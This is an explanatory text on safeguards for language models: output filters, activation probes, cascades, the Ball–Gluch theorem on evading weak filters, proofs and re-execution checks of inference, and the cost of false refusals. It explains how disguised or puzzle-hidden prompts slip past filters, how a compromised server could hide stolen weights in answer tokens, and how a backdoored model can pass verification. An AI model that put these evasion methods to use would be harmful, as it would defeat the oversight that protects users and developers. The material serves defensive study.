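An output filter reads the model's answer. Chat services show each token as the model produces it, so the filter can't wait for the full answer. After every token, Anthropic's output filter estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. Users can still read the tokens they have already received. The service also has to stop the answer promptly once the filter flags it. In one test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and Sharma and colleagues at first thought somebody had bypassed the filter.

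A filter can also read the model's activations, the values the model computes internally for each token. Such a filter, called an activation probe, needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced these values, but only someone who runs the model can install one.

A filter that reads only the prompt or only the answer can miss harm that shows up when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this weakness in Anthropic's earlier design. The researchers replaced it with an exchange classifier, which continuously checks the answer in the context of the prompt.

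### How a linear probe works

For a token at position t, let a_t be the list of activations that the model computes there, from one layer or several. A linear probe has a list of weights w of the same length and a constant b, and it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · a_t is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are three activations, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and b is −1. Then w · a_t + b = 3 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe classifies the exchange as probably harmful. To train a probe, developers run the model on labeled exchanges, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the estimates match the labels.

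Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation needed to filter a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. Running a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text, so Anthropic's system uses a running average of the sums. Suppose the average is −2 and each new sum counts for half of the updated average. One token with a sum of 4 raises the average only to 1, but three such tokens in a row raise it to 3.25. With a threshold of 3, the system would flag the text after three such tokens but not after one.

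The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge unfinished ones. If two exchanges open with the same harmless question and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most of the weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. Training then doesn't penalize the probe for treating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes it for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

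A linear probe is one of the simplest learned checks, but like DkNN, it depends on the representations of the model it checks. Still, when Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate filter than the scores of two separate filters agreed with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the filter therefore stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two filters.

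### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap filter on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap filter finds suspicious. Suppose the cheap filter costs 1% as much as the main model and passes on 5% of the traffic to a filter that costs 25% as much:

added cost = 1% + 5% × 25% = 2.25%

Running the second, more compute-intensive filter on all traffic would add 25% to the compute. The first filter can raise many false alarms because the texts it flags go to the second filter instead of being refused. If the second filter rejects one in a hundred of the harmless texts it receives, the cascade refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, even though the first filter flags 5%.

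The expensive filter never checks a text that the cheap one accepts, so an attacker who knows the design only needs to fool the cheap filter. If the cheap filter catches 99% of harmful texts and the expensive one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 94%. Someone who wants to drive up the operator's bill can send borderline texts. If the cheap filter sent every text to the expensive one, the cost in this example would be 26%.

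### Anthropic's filters, 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants, who knew the system's architecture, spent more than 3,000 hours on this by the paper's estimate. No submitted attack got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too impractical to deploy.

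The team then trained smaller filters with a much longer list of permitted content, for chemical weapons only. Automatically generated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, down from 86% when the model had only its own safety training. The filters refused 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These are good results, but the smaller filters were tested only against automated attacks. The human attackers had faced the earlier version, which refused too much traffic (44%) to be usable.

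Cunningham and colleagues closed that gap by having people attack four usable designs. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
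| Separate prompt and output filters (older design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last design guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier in December 2025, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. If the older design added about as much compute as the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the designs guarded different models.

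The cut in compute is the clearest gain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for the older design, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The breach counts are also small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none would occur about 12% of the time if attempts succeeded independently. The final design is probably harder to break than the older one, but one breach is too few to estimate how much harder.

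Nobody in the programme found an attack on the final design that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. The same had been true of other designs for a while. Expert testers outside the programme did find such general attacks on the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

An average refusal rate can also hide users whom a filter blocks almost every time. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, reports that the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, although the model scored at least 0.91 on the 14 puzzles that got through. No filter blocked any attempts with GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark doesn't establish why, but a filter trained to catch disguised requests might well block a puzzle whose question is deliberately hard to find.

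### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyber-attacks. Such prompts are hard to filter because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt.

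The main difficulty was long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses a short harmful request in a very long prompt. Using the highest score instead solves this, but each additional harmless token is another chance for a false alarm. One probe of that kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

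The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with a filter made by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself whether a prompt is an attack.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short questions about security, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
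| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model. It does about as well on many of the tests, but it misses twice as many of the disguised attacks.

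Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million prompts, a probe with a false alarm rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of 8.6% would flag about 7,000 harmless prompts and 91 attacks, so only about 1 in 78 flagged prompts would be an attack. Kramár and colleagues accordingly weight a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds.

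They also built a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- probe score at or below τ₁: accept
- between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the language model
- at or above τ₂: reject

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one lets the probe reject a prompt on its own when its confidence is high. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars on these comparisons mostly overlap.

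Google has deployed probes of this kind for Gemini users. Kramár and colleagues don't report how much misuse the probes prevent there, and they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

Independent researchers have also got forbidden information out of deployed models despite their filters, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported.

### A theorem about filters

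A better filter stops some of these attacks, but the history of detectors for adversarial images suggests that attackers will find new ones. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if a certain cryptographic tool exists, no filter that sits outside the model and has much less computing power can work for every model.

The tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. One version asks for the result of squaring a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11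 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In this small example, anyone can work out the answer from the repeating pattern. When the two primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a shortcut that works without them, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. Ball and colleagues replace these numbers with a puzzle that looks random, so the prompts the model writes still look ordinary. They then construct a second model that recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and follows the hidden instruction.

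The formal theorem starts from any language model M, which takes about t steps per token, and any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts. It establishes that a modified model M′ and a source of hostile prompts exist such that:

1. M′ responds to a hostile prompt almost exactly as M would respond to the harmful instruction hidden in it.
2. M′ behaves like M on nearly all ordinary prompts.
3. No filter that runs in much less than t^ε steps can tell hostile prompts from ordinary ones much better than by guessing, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1.

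The last point would not hold for a filter that rejects everything, so the theorem concerns filters that accept ordinary prompts. The assumption about time-lock puzzles is standard in cryptography but unproven. Quantum computers would break the version based on squaring, but cryptographers have proposed others that may resist them.

The 2025 paper gives stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, ordinary encryption can hide the instruction from every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one that uses more computation than the model. The same holds if the model publishes a key, as in public-key encryption. The problem remains even if the filter can rewrite prompts as well as reject them, provided that someone can mark text in a way that survives the rewriting.

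### How much weaker the filter must be

The gap between t^ε and t is much wider than the gap between the filter's and the model's running times in a typical cascade. The theorem doesn't fix the value of ε, but if ε is 1/2 and t is 10¹², it rules out filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A filter that uses 1% of the model's compute takes 10¹⁰ steps, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Read literally, it doesn't rule out Anthropic's or Google's designs either.

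The result is more relevant to models that reason at length before they answer. A prompt filter reads a prompt once, while such a model may spend many thousands of tokens on it, so the gap in computation grows with the length of the reasoning. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), which builds on the theorem, makes this comparison for filters that have to decide quickly after a shallow analysis and can't simulate long chains of reasoning or the detailed consequences of an answer.

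An operator could close the gap by using a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on Gluch's lecture at MIT, point out that the theorem doesn't exclude this. They add that such a filter would be as hard to trust as the model, and that an operator who did trust it could use it in place of the model. This argument against strong filters seems too quick. A filter only has to recognise harm, so its developers can train it for that one task, whereas the main model also has to please its users. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters were consistently more robust, so the operator can at least improve protection by using more computing power.

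### Filters on the output

An output filter checks the model's finished answer, so a puzzle in the prompt can't hide a plainly harmful answer from it. Ball and colleagues accept this and note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer. Their theorem about outputs concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers.

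For any model, they construct another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell from the original's harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In the proof, an answer counts as harmful if a puzzle hidden in its words has a harmful solution, and working out that solution may take far longer than any filter is allowed to run. The puzzle stands in for consequences that appear only years later. This is a fair way to show that some harms can escape every filter, but it has little bearing on a weapons recipe, which an expert can recognise by reading it.

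### Whether real models are like the constructed one

Most of the disagreement is about M′, which contains a routine that finds and solves puzzles. No honest developer would include such a routine. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that because M′ is a newly built wrapper around the original model, the theorem doesn't show that attackers can break an arbitrary deployed model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give two replies in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the version of the paper published at a machine-learning conference. First, an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the models has to protect against all of them, so one bad model is enough to refute a general guarantee. Second, they argue that real models sometimes behave in unusual ways that any user can trigger. They also report testing two small open filters on a collection of published jailbreak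 prompts, of which one missed about a third and the other about four fifths. They removed the claim of impossibility from the title, and they write that no external filter will work "in the worst case".

The first reply is persuasive for a regulator, or for a company that filters a model it bought, but less so for a developer that filters a model it trained honestly. The failure of the small filters supports the practical worry but not the theorem, since a better filter of the same size might have caught those prompts.

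A filter that attackers can beat may still make misuse much harder. M′ follows hidden instructions perfectly, but real models do worse when a request is disguised. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that got past the older filters to a set of hard science questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Attackers might find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

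The effect also compounds over a long project. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a scientific process. If the process has ten steps that all need detailed answers, the attacker gets all ten about 0.6% of the time. This assumes the steps are independent, which they probably aren't, since an attack that works on one question often works on others.

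### Reading the model from inside

The theorems apply to filters with black-box access, which can send prompts to the model and read its answers but can't examine its weights or activations. Ball and colleagues conclude that such filters can't make a model safe on their own, and that government auditors should have access to the weights. The title of their 2025 paper gives the philosophical version of this conclusion, that developers can't build the model's intelligence and the filter's judgement separately.

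The theorem doesn't cover activation probes because they read the model's internal values. A model that solved a hidden puzzle would have to represent the solution somewhere to act on it, and a probe might find it there. A probe that checks only the prompt, like Google's, would have to run after the model had solved the puzzle. Anthropic's probe keeps running while the model writes its answer, so it has a better chance of finding the solution.

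Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee detection either, since the scrambled circuits of Christiano and colleagues can hide a backdoor from a defender who reads them in full. Probes are much more likely to work on a model whose developers weren't trying to hide anything.

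## Verifying that the promised model produced the output

A filter protects users only if the provider runs both the filter and the advertised model. Customers who use a model over a network can't see whether it does. A provider could save money by answering with a smaller model, skip the computation and return a plausible answer, or change the model's answers before sending them. As with the misread stop sign, ruling out such cheating doesn't show that the answer is right.

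*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) mentions another motive, fairwashing, in which a provider uses an unbiased model during an audit and a biased one for its customers. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, some of which matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model calls tools. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its models from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

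### Freivalds' test

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts the claim if they are equal.

Take these matrices:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

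The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the provider returns a false C with 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

Half of the vectors expose the error. If the verifier repeats the test 20 times with fresh vectors, the false product goes undetected with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

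At least half of the vectors reveal any false product, whatever its size. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, changing the number in position j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of (AB − C)r by d, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. By the same argument, if the verifier draws the numbers in r from a million values instead of two, a single round misses an error at most one time in a million.

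Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications. One round of the test takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications, so 20 rounds take about a billion. The test never rejects a correct product.

The test works even if the provider knows everything about it except r. If the provider knew in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. The verifier must therefore choose r after receiving C, or keep it secret.

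### From matrices to neural networks

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, to the results. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh used this structure in Slalom, a system they presented in 2018. Slalom runs on a machine with an enclave, a part of the processor that other programs can't read or alter. Enclaves are slow, so Slalom sends the matrix multiplications to a fast but untrusted graphics processor. The enclave checks the results and computes the simple functions itself.

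The weights W are the same for every input, so the enclave can do part of the checking in advance. It picks a secret vector r and computes s = rW once. For each input x, the graphics processor returns y, which should equal Wx, and the enclave accepts if r · y = s · x.

Suppose W is the matrix A above and r is (1, 1), so s is (4, 6). For the input (5, 7), the correct output is (19, 43), and both sides of the check equal 62. If the processor returns (19, 44), the left side becomes 63 and the enclave rejects the result. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the multiplication takes about 17 million steps and the check takes about 8,000.

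Tramèr and Boneh reported that Slalom processed images 6 to 20 times as fast as an enclave that ran the whole network. The test requires exact equality, so they converted the network's fractional numbers to whole numbers.

SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) needs no special hardware. The client asks the server for a random weighted sum of all the values in the last layer. A short exchange of messages then reduces the server's claim about this sum to a claim about a random weighted sum of the values in the layer before, and so on back to the input. A server that lied about the output would almost certainly have to keep lying at every layer back to the input, which the client knows, so the client would catch the lie. The network must consist entirely of additions and multiplications, so Ghodsi and colleagues had to replace the usual activation functions with squaring. They tested networks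 of three and four layers.

Two other early systems replaced exact tests with statistical ones. CheckNet (Comiter and colleagues, 2019) is a kind of checksum for inference and doesn't require special hardware. Fides (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) trains a smaller copy of the promised model, runs it in an enclave, and uses a learned detector to compare its answers with the provider's. Kumar and colleagues reported that it detected attacks with up to 98% accuracy. But the copy's answers sometimes differ from the promised model's even when the provider is honest, and a provider that substituted another model with similar answers would probably pass.

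### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference gives a much stronger guarantee. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider writes the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for the committed weights. A customer can check this proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights. Faking a proof would require breaking the cryptography behind it.

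Anchuri and colleagues put the provider's typical overhead for this guarantee at 1,000 times the original computation or more. According to figures collected by Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM, a system for language models, needed 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Each run produces one token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days of commitments and 19 days of proving.

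### Proving a random sample

Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider runs the model and commits to its trace, the list of every value computed along the way. The commitment uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short string remains. The provider can later reveal any value and prove that it was in the list, using about 20 hashes for a list of a million.

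The verifier then tests a random path through the network:

1. It picks a random value in the output layer.
2. The provider reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the value and rejects if the result doesn't match.
4. It picks one of the revealed values from the previous layer at random and repeats the test, until it reaches the input.

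Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking single values chosen at random, but this often failed because two models' computations may differ noticeably only in the later layers. A path always includes those layers and ends at the real input.

The test works well against a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's actual trace. In one experiment, it distinguished a promised dog-versus-cat classifier from a substitute dog-versus-squirrel classifier, even on pictures of dogs, which both had learned to recognise. It also distinguished between versions of the language model Llama-2-7B.

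This check is much weaker against a provider that forges the trace. Suppose a language model has 32,000 possible next tokens, and the provider runs it correctly but then raises one token's score so that the model outputs it. Only one value in the trace is inconsistent, and a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting there. The verifier would need about 22,000 paths for an even chance of catching the change. In general, one path's guaranteed chance of catching a forger is at most 1 in N, where N is the width of the widest layer. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of forging traces, and every forged trace contained measurable inconsistencies, but a random path may miss them. They leave security against arbitrary forgery of a language model's output as an open problem.

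They argue that a low chance of detection can still deter cheating. If each dishonest answer has a 1% chance of being detected, a provider that cheats 500 times has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, and it may face a large penalty when caught. This argument applies to a company that routinely saves money by using a cheaper model, but detection is much less of a deterrent to an attacker who needs to change only one answer.

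Their other protocol uses two servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If the servers give different answers, a referee compares their traces at the halfway point. If the traces match there, the servers first disagree in the second half. Otherwise, they first disagree in the first half. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains, which it computes itself. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

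### Trusted hardware

Slalom uses an enclave to check another processor's work, but newer chips can run the whole model in isolation. The chip computes a hash of the program and weights it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. The customer compares the signed hash with the published one, a process called attestation. The provider can't load a cheaper model without changing the hash.

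This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip only has to run the model once. But the customer must trust the manufacturer, its handling of the keys, and the chip's resistance to attacks by anyone with physical control of it. The provider, whom the customer doesn't trust, often has that control.

### Running the model again

The most obvious check is to run the promised model on the same input and compare the answers. Even an honest provider can fail this test because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.1 gives 0.1, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.1) gives 0, because −999.9 rounds to −1,000. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which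 1,000 identical runs of one large model produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from what the verifier would have chosen. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Many systems then choose the next token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

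token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number, and T is the temperature, which controls how varied the output is. A computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so only differences in their logits can lead to different tokens.

Suppose the verifier computes totals of 2.4 for "dog", 2.1 for "cat" and 0.3 for "fox". The score is the highest total minus the total for the provider's token, so it is 0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 2.1 for "fox". Rounding might explain a score of 0.3, but 2.1 is harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages all the scores over many tokens, and rejects the output if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold from honest runs on trusted machines, much as a conformal check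 uses calibration data.

The verifier already has the provider's full answer, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether Token-DiFR could detect quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. When providers used 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish them from honest providers almost perfectly. Reducing the precision of only the model's short-term memory, a smaller change, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, when the honest runs came from different types of chip, the averaged score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large differences fixed this.

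The shared seed makes the test hard to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a simpler check that ignores the seed and measures how likely the provider's tokens are on average. A provider using a quantized model could pass it by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the change. Other tests without a seed compare sets of outputs. One needs about 100 reference answers for each prompt and still can't reliably detect 8-bit weights.

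A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values. The provider uses a random projection to compress these values into a short fingerprint, which it sends with the answer. Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the method doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. The provider could write any text, run the promised model over it, and send matching fingerprints. It would still have to run the promised model, which would remove the usual motive for substituting one that needs less compute.

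The verifier needs the model's weights for both methods, so customers can check open models but not closed ones. For Token-DiFR, the verifier must also control the seed, unless it sets the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could serve the real model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

### Detecting stolen weights

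The same comparison can help a developer detect theft of its model's weights. An attacker who has taken over a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a separate verification server re-runs the model on a random sample of the logged answers, using the recorded seeds, and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced.

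The attacker can still hide information wherever the verifier would accept more than one token. If the verifier would accept k tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ k bits. For example, if it accepts only one token at 98 of 100 positions and either of two tokens at the other 2, the attacker can hide at most 2 bits in those 100 tokens. Without the check, an attacker choosing freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 could hide about 1,660 bits in them, though the text would be gibberish.

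Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send, using an open model with 30 billion parameters. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, and the difference matters a great deal for a service that produces billions of tokens. They also warn that an attacker might find prompts for which the verifier accepts more alternatives.

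Their limit on leakage depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server is honest, and nobody has tampered with its copy of the model.
- A log that nobody can alter records every input, output and seed.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the server will re-run.
- Every message that leaves the data centre answers a recorded request.
- Nothing leaks through side channels, such as the timing of replies.

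The attacker may control the customers' prompts and seeds and everything on the inference server. This assumption is realistic for a company that can isolate a small verification system more easily than all its inference servers. If the attacker learned which answers would be re-run, they could put the stolen data in the others.

### Disputes with money at stake

EigenAI, a commercial platform, removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. As Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) explain in *EigenAI*, every provider that handles a request must use the same type of graphics processor, the same driver and specially written arithmetic routines, so that honest runs agree to the last bit. The company's scheme then works as follows:

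1. The provider deposits money, runs the model, and publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer with a signed receipt.
2. For a fixed period, anyone can challenge the result.
3. If someone does, a randomly chosen committee re-runs the request inside enclaves, and each member votes on whether its output is identical to the provider's.
4. If at least two thirds vote that it is, the result stands. Otherwise the provider loses some of its deposit and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

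Unchallenged answers take little more computation than ordinary inference, because nobody re-runs them. Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but that verifier can't decide the dispute alone, and they assume that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the deposited money are honest. Under the voting rule, six dishonest members of a committee of nine could approve a false answer, but only four would be needed to penalise an honest provider, who would then get five of the six votes required.

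The scheme also assumes that the enclaves are secure and that someone will challenge a suspicious answer. It suits cases such as prediction markets, where a party that loses money has a reason to challenge an answer. A chatbot user has much less reason to do so, and may not be able to tell that anything is wrong.

### Which methods are ready

The table compares the methods by what they require and what an accepted result means.

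| Method | Computation | What the customer must trust | What acceptance means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Many minutes of proving per token for large models | The cryptography and the published commitment | The committed model produced this exact output |
| Random-path proof | Milliseconds of proving | The commitment, and that the provider didn't forge the trace | The provider probably didn't use a very different model |
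| Trusted hardware | One run on a suitable chip | The chip's maker and its physical security | The attested program ran in isolation |
| Identical re-execution | A second run for each disputed answer | The re-runners and identical equipment | The output matches bit for bit |
| Token-DiFR | One fast pass over sampled answers | The verifier, its weights and its calibration runs | The provider's setup is close to the promised one |
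| Tests without a seed | Up to about 100 extra answers per prompt | The verifier's reference model | The outputs are statistically similar |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close some of these methods are to practical use, based on the products of four large providers. It calls attestation of models running in enclaves "near-term", or roughly two to three years away. Google and Nvidia already offer the hardware, but none of the four providers lets customers use it to verify the answers of its language models. Zero-knowledge proofs need further research, as do hardware certificates that tie each output to its input and weights, and the paper puts both roughly five to ten years away.

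Ansari did not rate re-execution or statistical tests. Karvonen and colleagues have released software that works with vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, so customers can already test some providers at temperature zero. This makes re-execution the most practical option for open models today. For closed models, customers mostly have to trust the provider or an auditor with access to the weights. Ansari finds that no method is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

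### A valid proof of a bad model

All of these methods compare the computation with a reference copy or commitment that they take as given. Anchuri and colleagues, for example, assume that the commitment to the weights was computed correctly at the end of training. If the model contained a backdoor by then, the commitment is to the backdoored weights. When an attacker presents the trigger, the provider can run the model faithfully and produce a valid proof of the answer the attacker wanted.

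Re-execution fails in the same way, because the verifier's copy contains the same backdoor and returns the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their defence against weight theft, which detects a server that departs from the model's normal behaviour but not a model whose normal behaviour is to reveal its own weights.

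## What checks cost in availability

A check that rejects suspicious answers prevents some integrity failures by returning no answer. The operator intends this for harmful requests, but legitimate users whose requests resemble harmful ones also get no answer.

### How many rejections are right

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A check that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 attacks a day, but it will also refuse about 5,000 legitimate requests that would otherwise have been answered. Only about 2% of the requests it rejects will be malicious.

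If m is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the false rejection rate, then:

share of rejections that are right = mc / (mc + (1 − m)f)

For half of the rejections in this example to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one legitimate request in 10,500. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's latest filter design. At that rate, the service would refuse 500 legitimate requests a day, and 16% of its rejections would be correct.

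The operator can move the threshold, which changes both numbers. The rates in this table are invented, but real filters show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Strict | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one adds 300 refusals for each extra attack stopped, and moving from the middle one to the strict one adds about 11,000. The strict threshold might be justified if a single attack could help someone make a weapon, but not if the filter only blocks insults. Selective prediction has a similar trade-off between coverage and error, but this one is much steeper because attacks are rare.

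False rejections also add up over a long task. If an agent needs 200 requests to finish a job and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being falsely rejected, the chance of at least one false rejection is 63%. In practice, false rejections probably cluster, so most people never see one while a security engineer sees them throughout the day.

### Delay

Legitimate users also wait for the check, even when it accepts their requests. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says an extra automated check can delay some answers, but doesn't give the length of the delay. In June 2026, OpenAI suggested that users who didn't want to wait could retry with a faster model that might be less capable.

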